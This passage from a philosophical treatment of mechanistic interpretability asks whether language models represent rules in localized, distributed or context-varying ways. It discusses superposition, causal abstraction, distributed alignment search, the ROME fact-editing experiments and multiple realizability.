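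They also built a small network with 20 units in its middle layer and trained it to link 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen meanings. It reached 99.9% accuracy with no unit reserved for any word. Removing a middle unit typically caused a few more errors on several words, whereas a network with one unit per word would have lost one word completely. They then added random noise to the middle layer's connections and retrained the network on only some of the words. It also improved on the words they had left out, because all the words depended on the same weights. Random pairings contain no rule, so the simulation shows only that individual facts can share units and weights. The ape example, in which a general fact has its own carrier, is closer to what the distributed view requires.

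### More features than neurons

A network may also spread out its representations to fit in more features. A feature is a property of the input that the network registers, such as the presence of a curve or a French word. If each feature needed its own neuron, or its own direction at right angles to all the others, a layer of 4,000 neurons could hold at most 4,000 features. In superposition, a network stores more features than this by using directions that are only roughly at right angles.

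In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the first clear demonstration. They trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a regular pentagon.

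The pentagon arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature has the value 1, a reading along either neighbour gives about 0.31 for a feature that is absent. Readings along the other two directions are negative, and the network's output function turns negative values into zero. Larger spaces can hold many more features with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The textbook-style account *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two conditions for superposition to be worthwhile: few features are active at once, and the network can tolerate some interference. It adds that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions. By that reasoning, subject-verb agreement, which comes up in nearly every English sentence, is a poor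 candidate for superposition, and a rule about a rare legal formula is a better one.

Researchers now disagree about how much superposition real language models contain. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the standard evidence, much of which came from an older image model called InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense, but 99–100% of them are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. Linsefors (*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026) expects little superposition among a transformer's neurons, because interference everywhere would produce too much noise, but does expect it in the residual stream, the vector that runs through the whole model and that each block reads from and adds its results to.

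The residual stream is the strongest case for the distributed view, whoever is right about neurons, because its individual dimensions have no special status. Elhage and colleagues explain, for similar vectors, that engineers could apply a linear transformation to all the values and undo it in the weights that read them. Every dimension would then mean something else, but the model would behave exactly as before. A strict localist therefore can't point to a small built-in part of the residual stream as the place where a rule is represented. Directions in the stream can still be stable. Shone and Dunlap found that what a neuron adds to the stream keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

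### When a simple model describes a network

To claim that a subspace carries a rule, a researcher needs to define what it means for a network to implement that rule. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) does this with the theory of causal abstraction. In this theory, a causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the values of others. An intervention overrides some of these mechanisms, for instance by fixing a variable at 1. Neural networks and simple algorithms are both causal models.

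Let *L* be the network and *H* the simple model. Write *L*ᵢ for the network after an intervention *i*, and Run(*L*ᵢ) for the values all its variables then take. The alignment map, τ, turns states of the network into states of the simple model. A companion map, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the simple model. The simple model is a correct abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

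τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*)).

In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention first and carrying it out on the simple model.

The simplest alignment maps group neurons into sets, one for each variable of the simple model, with a function that maps their activations to the variable's values. They ignore the neurons left over. Geiger, Harding and Icard call the result a constructive abstraction. They also allow a translation before the grouping, which re-describes the network in new variables without losing any information, for example by rotating a layer's activation space. A network then implements an algorithm if the grouping works after some translation of a permitted kind.

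Under this definition, the disagreement about localizability is about which translations to permit. The strict view permits none and also requires each group to be very small. The distributed view, as researchers usually apply it, permits rotations and other linear translations, and looser views permit more.

### The "same relation?" circuit

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a task that psychologists have used to test abstract thought in children and animals. The input is two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise.

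With objects coded as 0 or 1, a simple circuit with inputs A1 to A4 solves the task. B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal and 0 otherwise, and B2 does the same for A3 and A4. The output C is 1 (yes) if B1 and B2 are equal.

The neural network that implements this circuit has four inputs, *x*1 to *x*4, two hidden layers of four neurons, and one output. Every neuron replaces a negative result with 0, an operation called ReLU. The first hidden layer computes

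*h*1 = ReLU(*x*1 − *x*2), *h*2 = ReLU(*x*2 − *x*1), *h*3 = ReLU(*x*3 − *x*4), *h*4 = ReLU(*x*4 − *x*3).

At most one of *h*1 and *h*2 is above zero, so their sum, *p*, is the size of the difference within the first pair. Likewise, *q* = *h*3 + *h*4 is the difference within the second pair. The second hidden layer computes

*g*1 = ReLU(*p* − *q*), *g*2 = ReLU(*q* − *p*), *g*3 = *p*, *g*4 = *q*,

and the output is

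*y* = ReLU(*g*1 + *g*2 − 0.99*g*3 − 0.99*g*4).

An output of 0 means yes and anything above 0 means no. If only one pair matches, *y* is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If both match, it is 0. If neither matches, the sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. The two negative weights are unnecessary when inputs are only 0 or 1, but they matter when inputs can take more values. If the differences within the pairs are 3 and 1, neither pair matches and the answer should be yes, but without these weights the output would be 2, which means no. The design comes from a larger network that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) built by hand for triangles, squares and pentagons in *Causal Abstraction*.

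The alignment map groups *h*1 and *h*2 as B1, which has the value 1 when *h*1 and *h*2 are equal, and groups *h*3 and *h*4 as B2. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit. An interchange intervention can test the grouping. Suppose the base input is 1, 1, 0, 1, where only the first pair matches, and the source input is 1, 0, 0, 0, where only the second pair matches. The network then runs on the base input, but with *h*1 and *h*2 set to the values they have on the source input.

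| Run | *h*1 to *h*4 | *g*1 to *g*4 | *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Source input (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base input with *h*1 and *h*2 from the source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |

The circuit predicts this result because the swap sets B1 to 0, B2 is already 0, and equal values give yes. Neither input produces yes by itself, so the swap cannot have succeeded just by copying the source's output. The circuit's predictions hold for all 256 combinations of a base and a source input.

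Even in this tidy network, no single neuron carries "the first pair matches". If the source is 0, 1, 0, 0, its first pair also differs, but the difference shows up in *h*2. Copying only *h*1 into the base run changes nothing, so the answer stays no, although the circuit predicts yes. The same pair of neurons carries the variable for every input.

### Rotating the neurons

Training rarely produces such neat groups. An example from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, shows how a sound alignment can be invisible neuron by neuron. A network with two hidden neurons decides whether two inputs are both 1. It computes

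*h*1 = 0.94*x*1 − 0.34*x*2, *h*2 = 0.34*x*1 + 0.94*x*2,

and answers yes if *h*1 + *h*2 is more than 1.8. These hidden values are just the two inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees.

Copying *h*1 from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) gives a sum of about 1.54, and the answer stays no. If *h*1 carried the first input, the answer would have changed to yes. It does change to yes, with a sum of about 1.88, after rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees, swapping in the first coordinate from the (1, 1) run and reapplying the rotation. The first input's one fixed carrier is therefore a direction that runs across both neurons. Because the network has two dimensions for only two features, this example shows that a code can be distributed without superposition.

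In larger networks nobody knows the right rotation beforehand, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search to find it. The network's weights stay frozen while training adjusts only the rotation, to maximize how often swaps in the chosen subspace change the output as the simple model predicts.

They applied it to the "same relation?" task in 2023, using small networks that had learned the task from examples and solved it perfectly, even for objects absent from training. In the first hidden layer, the best rotation reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.00 for a model that computes both relations. The best alignment from a search through groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. In a layer of 16 neurons, giving each relation 8 dimensions produced the perfect score, but giving each only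 2 still produced 0.97.

The group search covered only neighbouring neurons, so a scattered group might have done better than 0.60. The scores also come from the examples used to fit the rotation. Still, the gap is large, and overfitting is unlikely to explain it, because accuracy stayed near chance when the researchers ran the method on untrained networks of modest size. Accuracy rose only when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input, which gave the search a lot of random structure to fit.

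Even with a perfect score, the subspace for "the first pair matches" might simply hold both objects, leaving later layers to compare them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore used a second rotation to look for the first object's identity inside it. Accuracy was about 0.51, no better than guessing, so the network had computed the relation and discarded the objects.

A second experiment, which had a different result, used BERT, an early language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A subspace appeared to carry the relation between the two words, again with an accuracy of 1.00. But unlike the subspace in the first experiment, this one could be split into a representation of the first word and a representation of the second, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The subspace stored the two words,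 and BERT worked out their relation later, elsewhere in the network. The perfect score alone was therefore not enough to show that the subspace represented the relation.

### A price rule in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model that had not been trained for the task. Alpaca has 7 billion weights and is small and old by present standards. They gave it a price range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, then a single price, and told it to answer yes if the price fell within the range and no otherwise. It answered correctly 85% of the time.

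The researchers compared four simple models, all of which solve the task perfectly. The first checks whether the price is above the lower limit and keeps the result as a yes-or-no value. The second keeps two such values, one for each limit. The third computes the midpoint of the range and measures the price's distance from it, and the fourth carries the whole range forward as a single item. Behaviour alone could not distinguish the four models, which is the situation Quine described, but interchange interventions could. The best accuracies for the two models with limit checks were 0.90 and 0.86, compared with around 0.50 for random rotations. The midpoint and whole-range models reached 0.70 and 0.72, compared with around 0.60 for random rotations.

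Each limit check took up 5–10% of the model's 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400, which is a small share of the space but far more than a single dimension. The checks were clearest in a particular layer and at a particular position in the text, and later appeared at the final position, where the model gives its answer. The pattern that carries the rule is therefore fixed only relative to a layer and a position.

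If one fixed pattern carries the rule, it should keep working when the details of the task change. A rotation learned for prices between 5.49 and 8.49 dollars had an accuracy of 0.94 in that range and 0.95 for prices between 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction reduced the best score for the two-limit model from 0.86 to 0.83, as did asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". With the new answer words, agreement with the original results was weaker in the last layers, where the model prepares its output. Even on 1,000 prices that Alpaca got wrong, swaps had the predicted effect up to 71% of the time, which suggests that the same mechanism was at work and narrowly missed the right answer.

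This is good evidence of a causal common factor for one rule in one model. The headline figures are the best from several layers, positions and search runs, so they somewhat overstate the result. All the variations also stayed close to the original task, an English instruction about a range of dollar prices.

### Addition on a clock face

A network trained on modular addition shows even more clearly how localizability depends on the choice of parts. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, then worked out how it did so.

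The network turns each number into an angle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The transformer represents the angle of a number *a* by its cosine and sine, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. It combines the two inputs according to the identity

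cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*),

along with the matching one for the sine. Each possible answer *c* then gets a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct remainder.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score 1 and the runner-up 0.998. The network added the scores from five frequencies, which widened the gap. Removing these five frequencies left the network unable to do the task, while removing all the others did not hurt its performance.

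The rule can be described in terms of frequencies, which mathematicians call Fourier terms, as just five angles and one operation on them, but it is spread across the network's embedding, attention heads and hundreds of neurons. A strict localist would therefore have to deny that this network has the rule of modular addition, even though researchers understand its method in more detail than almost anything else a trained network does. On the distributed view, the network plainly has the rule, because the same five frequencies help to produce every sum.

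### Whether only linear maps should count

Nearly all of this research uses linear maps, such as rotations, to look for carriers, partly because networks are themselves mostly linear. A neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so if a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it in one step. Elhage and colleagues expect training to favour such codes, since a network would need several layers to read most others.

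Another reason is that a linear map can compute little of the rule by itself. For example, it can't compute whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are the same. Any weighted sum of the inputs, with or without a constant added, gives values for (0, 0) and (1, 1) that add up to the same total as its values for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Giving 1 for "same" and 0 for "different" would require totals of 2 and 0. So if a researcher can read "same" from a hidden layer with a linear map, the network has already made the comparison. An unrestricted map could make the comparison itself, and a flexible enough map can match almost any algorithm to a network. The BERT experiment limits this argument, though, because interchange accuracy also depends on what the later layers do with the swapped values. Even a linear alignment can therefore attribute to a subspace computation that those layers perform.

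Linear carriers also seem to help with prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite 2025 work in which Huang and colleagues located causal variables using only linear maps, then used those variables to predict how well a model would do on altered versions of a task. Other prediction methods could fail on such versions. In the price task, an altered version might give the prices in Turkish lira. If the network converts the new input into its usual format, the old mechanism can process it from there.

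Some networks nevertheless use codes that no linear map can separate. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. Suppose the first position has size 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. The sequence *a*, *b*, *a* is then 1.01 in the *a* direction and 0.1 in the *b* direction. Both directions contain information about every position, so no rotation can isolate a subspace that holds only the first symbol. Decoding the sequence requires identifying the largest component, removing it and examining what remains. The researchers called the codes onions because they have to be peeled in layers.

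Another apparent exception turned out to depend on the choice of variables. Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model trained on the board game Othello had a non-linear representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues soon found a linear one by labeling each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by color. A failed search for a linear carrier may mean only that the researcher tested the wrong simple model.

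Multi-dimensional features are a milder complication. Engels and colleagues showed that pretrained language models have features that do not reduce to single directions, such as a circle for the days of the week. The angles in modular addition are another example. A circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate that plane. These features are therefore counterexamples to the idea that a concept is always one direction, but they are consistent with the idea that it occupies a linear subspace. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model.

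Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues think the theory should not assume linearity, because that might rule out real structure. They prefer to treat each way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis to test. This seems right as a matter of definition. A network that uses an onion code applies the same code to every sequence, so it has a fixed way of storing the first symbol. A supporter of the distributed view can accept this code, but the carrier is then whatever a certain decoding procedure extracts. The supporter has to show that the network itself decodes its states this way, which is much easier with a linear code.

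### The objection from unused routes

Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised a more troubling objection to these interventions in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). They argued that swapping values in a subspace can change a network's behaviour just as a researcher predicts, but through a route the network does not normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that returns its input unchanged. It has three hidden values, *h*1 = *x*, *h*2 = 0 and *h*3 = *x*, and its output is 2*h*2 + *h*3. The output doesn't depend on *h*1, and *h*2 could affect it but is zero for every input, so only *h*3 carries the input to the output. Suppose a researcher picks the direction that runs equally along *h*1 and *h*2, and replaces the component along it in a run on 2 with the component from a run on 5. The hidden values change from (2, 0, 2) to (3.5, 1.5, 2). The output becomes 2 × 1.5 + 2 =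 5, as if this direction carried the input.

The swap works because *h*1 carries the information and *h*2 affects the output, although the two are unconnected in normal operation. Ablating the same direction is just as misleading, because it turns (2, 0, 2) into (1, −1, 2) and the output drops to 0. We can see the mistake only by looking at the neurons, since switching off both *h*1 and *h*2 leaves the output at 2. Makelov, Lange and Nanda reported similar cases in real language models, in tasks that involve recalling facts and identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something.

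In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the technical definition of an illusion was too broad because it can also cover explanations that everyone would want to accept. They attributed the illusions in real models to how Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained and evaluated their subspaces, but credited the paper with moving the field forward.

The reply is right that a direction can be correct even if part of it has no effect on the output. In the two-neuron network above, the output depends only on the sum of *h*1 and *h*2. The direction for the first input, (0.94, 0.34), therefore includes a part that cannot affect the output, yet the alignment is correct by construction. Such parts are almost unavoidable in large models. In GPT-2 Small, for example, each layer of 3,072 neurons writes into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the layer's activation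 space have no effect on later computation.

But the three-value network still shows that successful swaps are not enough. Its false carrier passes every interchange test, including tests on new inputs, because *h*1 always follows the input. A researcher who relied on that carrier could steer the network perfectly and still be wrong about how the network produces its ordinary outputs. To rule this out, the researcher has to check that the part of the subspace that affects the output also varies with the input when nobody intervenes.

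Tests on new inputs do catch a cruder error, in which the search merely exploits random structure. Wu and colleagues ran their search on a copy of Alpaca's architecture with random weights, which could not do the price task. The search still found alignments with up to 69% accuracy, about the accuracy of always predicting the most common answer. The accuracy of these alignments fell to zero on the tests with new price ranges, extra text and different answer words.

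## The context-varying view: several mechanisms carry one rule

A network may follow a rule reliably even though no single pattern carries the rule in every case. It might make verbs agree with their subjects through one set of attention heads in statements and another set in questions. The context-varying view still counts such a network as having the rule.

People use more than one mechanism for the same rule when they do arithmetic. Most adults remember that 6 × 7 is 42 but work out 46 × 37 on paper, and nobody concludes that they lack the rule of multiplication. Their two methods are connected, however, because the written one uses the remembered products. Defenders of the view have to explain what connects the mechanisms in a network, or else any set of unrelated mechanisms that gives the right answers will count as a rule.

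### One function, many physical bases

The philosophical case comes from a debate about whether mental states are brain states. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, considered the theory that pain is one particular physical and chemical state of the brain. If that is true, mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be capable of this state, and creatures that cannot feel pain must be incapable of it. The theory was meant to cover every mental state, so a single counterexample would refute it, such as hunger having a different physical basis in an octopus than in a mammal. Putnam thought such a counterexample was overwhelmingly probable. He proposed instead that pain is a functional state, defined by its relations to sensory inputs, behaviour and other states. Philosophers call such a state multiply realizable because different physical states can play the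 same role.

Putnam treated this as an empirical matter, because a function that could have many physical bases may in fact have only one. He pointed out that octopus and mammal eyes evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up with almost identical structures.

Fodor (1974) extended the argument to whole sciences in *Special Sciences*. His example was Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. People pay with strings of shell beads, dollar bills or signed checks, and these exchanges have nothing interesting in common physically. Economists could write a separate law for each physical form of money, but they would lose the generalization that made the subject worth studying. Fodor also used the variety of physical bases to explain why such laws have exceptions. Each basis follows its own physical laws, and some bases will occasionally fail to produce the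 usual result. Similarly, a language model with separate mechanisms for short and long sentences might break the agreement rule only in long ones, and we would have to look at the mechanisms to understand why.

The claim about networks concerns a single system, whereas octopuses and mammals are different systems. Fodor also thought that different neural structures might serve the same function at different times in one organism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes how later philosophers developed this idea. In 1993 Ronald Endicott cited evidence that other parts of a person's brain can take over a function after an injury. That year Terence Horgan suggested that a mental state might have several physical bases in one person at once, though he stressed that nobody knew whether it did. Critics replied that functions usually return in a weaker form after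 brain damage, so it is debatable whether they are still the same functions.

Researchers can investigate Horgan's suggestion directly in language models. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a model used different circuits when the same task was presented in different templates (fixed sentence patterns with gaps to fill). In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits found using one version of a task often failed to explain the model's behaviour on another. However, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that, on average, 73% of the attention heads associated with a task were the same for prompts that gave examples and prompts that gave an instruction.

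### Budding's relaxed condition

Budding defends a more cautious position. She drops Davies's requirement that all the inputs a rule covers share an identical physical property, and requires only that the network map inputs with similar meanings to nearby points in its vector space. The patterns for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" can then differ slightly, as long as they are close enough for the network to process them in the same way.

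This relaxes only the condition on inputs, and Budding still requires a causal common factor behind all the outputs. A network with unrelated mechanisms for statements and questions would therefore fail her test for the agreement rule as a whole, though it might pass for each type of sentence separately. Her argument only partly supports the context-varying view, because it lets the representation of the input vary but not the mechanism that responds to it.

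Inputs that are close together are likely to share a mechanism, because a small change in a neuron's inputs usually changes its output only a little. But they don't always share one. Suppose one neuron responds when a certain value is above 0.5, another responds when it is below 0.5, and both make the answer "Paris" more likely. Inputs with values of 0.49 and 0.51 then get the same answer from different neurons. Inputs that start far apart, such as an English question and its French translation, may share a mechanism if earlier layers convert them into a common format.

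Budding says the embedding layer groups similar inputs. But in a standard transformer, this layer gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs, apart from any information about its position. Later layers therefore have to group sentences that are worded differently but mean the same thing. She grants that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs follow identical pathways. Her evidence that they do is indirect and comes mainly from an experiment in which researchers changed individual facts in a language model.

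### Editing a single fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) examines single facts, the narrowest case of a rule, in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion weights), two language models that are now long out of date.

Researchers used causal tracing to find where the model recalls a fact. The method runs the model three times. In the first run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal state to its value from the first run. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more important that state is. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points.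 Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, the feedforward layers contributed much more than the attention layers.

Meng and colleagues concluded that ordinary neurons in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name. They tested this by rewriting facts with a method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which treats the output weights of one such layer, a matrix *W*, as a memory. The memory receives a vector called a key, which stands for the subject, and returns a vector called a value, which stands for what the layer recalls about it. The new key, *k*₁, is the average of the layer's activations at the end of the subject's name, after various random lead-in texts. The new value, *v*₁, is a vector that makes the model give the desired false answer, and the researchers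 find it by optimization. The edited matrix is

*W* + (*v*₁ − *Wk*₁)*u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*₁), where *u* = *C*⁻¹*k*₁.

The matrix *C* describes how keys typically vary in Wikipedia text. When the layer receives *k*₁, the added term is *v*₁ − *Wk*₁, so the layer now returns *v*₁. For any other key *k*, the added term is the same vector multiplied by *u*ᵀ*k* / *u*ᵀ*k*₁. This factor is near 1 for keys that closely resemble *k*₁ and should be small for most others. The method therefore depends on a kind of closeness between keys in a middle layer, not between word embeddings.

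If the edited layer contains a causal common factor for the fact, the edit should change the answer to every wording of the question and leave other facts alone. One edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The researchers then checked rephrased prompts about Curie and prompts about similar people, such as the physicist Robert Millikan. The paraphrase score is the share of rephrased prompts for which the new answer is more probable than the old one. The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer, which is correct for them, is still more probable than the new one. The researchers tested 7,500 edits in GPT-2 XL and 2,000 in GPT-J.

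| Model | Condition | Paraphrase score | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Before editing | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | After ROME | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | After ordinary training on the new fact | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-J | Before editing | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J | After ROME | 99.1% | 78.9% |
| GPT-J | After ordinary training on the new fact | 96.6% | 10.3% |

ROME lowered the neighbourhood scores, which were already mediocre before editing, by only three or four points. Ordinary training shows why both the paraphrase and neighbourhood scores matter. After training on the new fact, GPT-J gave the new answer for almost all the paraphrases, but also for nearly nine in ten of the similar subjects.

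Budding takes the ROME results as preliminary evidence for causal common factors, with some reservations. The edits scored imperfectly, which may mean that some missed the common factor, or that the factors for different facts overlap, so that changing one disturbs another. Several layers of a network also often do similar work, so a common factor may extend over more layers than causal tracing finds. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) later found that tracing results barely predict where an edit will succeed.

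The experiment is also a weaker test of her relaxed condition than it seems. The rephrased prompts keep the subject's name, and ROME takes its key from the end of that name. All the prompts therefore contain the same words where the key is taken, which is close to the identical property that Davies demanded. A better test of closeness would use prompts that describe the subject without naming it, such as "Marie Curie's husband".

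In one respect, the results support the context-varying view more than Budding's. ROME's edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Anyone who requires a common mechanism must say that the model has two facts here. On the context-varying view, it can have one fact with two mechanisms, and we can predict which one a prompt will use from whether the landmark or the city comes first.

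### Different simple models for different inputs

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) made the idea of several mechanisms measurable in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10, *X*, *Y* and *Z*, until it made no mistakes. They then compared several simple models of what it does. In one, the network computes *X* + *Y* and then adds *Z*. In another, it starts with *Y* + *Z*. In others, it keeps one of the numbers separate until the end.

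Distributed alignment search showed that the network kept the three numbers separate up to layer 4 and had only the full sum by layer 11. Between these layers, none of the nontrivial simple models was entirely accurate. The model that starts with *X* + *Y* did better than those that start with another pair, probably because the network reads from left to right and cannot use *Z* when it processes *Y*.

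A simple model that correctly predicts 70% of interchange interventions could be roughly right about all the inputs, or exactly right about some and completely wrong about others. Geiger and other colleagues addressed this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) by looking for the largest set of inputs on which a simple model made no errors. Pîslar and colleagues considered that too rigid, because a single failed intervention counts as total failure, so they allow some error and assign different inputs to different simple models.

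A combined model divides the inputs into groups, Δ₁ to Δₖ, and uses a different simple model for each group. For example, a network might add *X* and *Y* first if *X* is at most 3, add *Y* and *Z* first if *X* is 4 to 6, and add all three numbers at once if *X* is larger. Under the combined model, this network computes the intermediate sum 7 for 2 + 5 + 9 and 14 for 5 + 5 + 9.

The last group, Δₖ, contains the inputs that no informative model explains. It gets a trivial model, which says only that the network goes from the input to the right answer and is therefore always correct. The strength of a combined model is the share of inputs that do not need the trivial model:

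strength = 1 − (number of inputs in Δₖ) / (number of all inputs).

Faithfulness is interchange intervention accuracy. A researcher can make any account perfectly faithful by assigning every input to the trivial model, but the account then has zero strength. Assigning every input to one informative model gives the account full strength but risks many wrong predictions.

To find a good compromise, Pîslar and colleagues test each simple model on every pair of inputs, swapping the relevant state in both directions. They rank the inputs by how many swaps succeeded and add them to a group one at a time, as long as the group's average accuracy stays above a chosen threshold. They keep the largest group found for any simple model, then repeat the process with the remaining inputs.

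They also applied the method to a logic task with 64 possible inputs, such as "not (not *X* and *Y*)" with *X* and *Y* each true or false. At 100% faithfulness in layer 10, no single model explained more than half of the inputs, while one pair of models explained 75% and another pair 88%. At a threshold of 80%, each model alone covered all the inputs, so combining models didn't help. In the addition task too, combined models did better at thresholds of 90% or more but not at 80%.

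These figures are less impressive when compared with what swaps that have no effect would score. With such swaps, a simple model about the value of *X* would still appear perfect on the 32 logic inputs in which *X* is true (50% of the inputs), because replacing one true value with another should change nothing. A second model, about the value of *X* after any "not" in front of it, would appear perfect on half of the remaining 32, bringing the total to 75%. So the pair that reached 75% could have done so without finding any mechanism. The 88% is better evidence, since swaps with no effect would reach only 75% for that pair too. The 80% threshold is also low for a model about *X*. Changing *X* should affect the answer in only about a quarter of all swaps, so swaps with no effect would be right about 75% of the time.

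Even a real gain doesn't necessarily mean that the network has several mechanisms. Pîslar and colleagues acknowledge that the simple models partly describe different stages of the same calculation. If the network has finished adding *X* and *Y* by layer 7 for some inputs but not others, the best description of layer 7 will vary, even if the network follows the same steps every time.

The method also uses the same swaps to group the inputs and to score the groups. It lists the inputs in each group but does not explain what they have in common. The division by the size of *X* was only an illustration. The lists would not show which simple model to use for a sum the network had never seen.

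### The need for a selection condition

The context-varying view therefore needs a selection condition, which is a statement, made before testing, of which mechanism handles which inputs. Without one, the view requires hardly more than behavioural conformity. If all of a network's outputs are right, we can always assign each input to whatever in the network produced its output. Even Evans's speaker with the memorised list would pass if we counted each of the 100 entries as a separate context.

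Putnam and Fodor both warned against treating "either of these two states" as a single state, though they were arguing against reducing mental states to physical ones. If hunger has one physical basis in mammals and another in octopuses, a defender of the brain-state theory could define "either of these two states" as a single physical state. Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc, and Fodor used an example to explain the problem. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat. But it is not a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate production or heat, even though the statement is true. By the same reasoning, "mechanism A or mechanism B" counts as a mechanism for a rule only if something makes A and B belong together.

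Reductionists, who think that mental states are physical states, found a more defensible way to handle mental states with several physical bases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, David Lewis argued in 1969 that an identity between a mental and a physical state may hold only within a certain domain. Pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as the winning lottery number can be 3 one week and 61 another without contradiction. In science, what temperature is also depends on the domain. In a gas it is the average energy of the molecules' motion, but a vacuum can have a temperature without having molecules. Physicists can tell whether they are dealing with a gas or a vacuum before they measure its temperature, so they know which account applies.

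The condition that determines which mechanism handles an input should depend on something we can check before seeing whether the mechanism works. "Mechanism A handles questions and mechanism B handles statements" meets this requirement, but "mechanism A handles the inputs on which it succeeds" does not. The condition also has to be much shorter than a list of the inputs, and researchers have to test it on inputs they did not use to find it. The tests for each group of inputs should include swaps that ought to change the output, so that swaps with no effect cannot pass.

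We also need a reason to treat the mechanisms as versions of one rule. Jaegwon Kim objected to multiple realization because he thought states with different causal powers are different kinds of state. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017), are less sceptical but think that defenders have rarely said what makes two things the same in one respect and different in another. They count digital and analogue watches as different realizations of a watch because they keep time by different means, but not two analogue watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length. For them, the differences must affect how the things do their shared job and be greater than the ordinary variation within one type.

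Both requirements apply when researchers find different attention heads at work on agreement in English and in French. First, the heads that differ should carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural, not merely recognise the language. Second, the circuits for the two languages should differ from each other more than two circuits found using separate samples of English sentences do. Otherwise, the apparent second mechanism may only be noise in the method.

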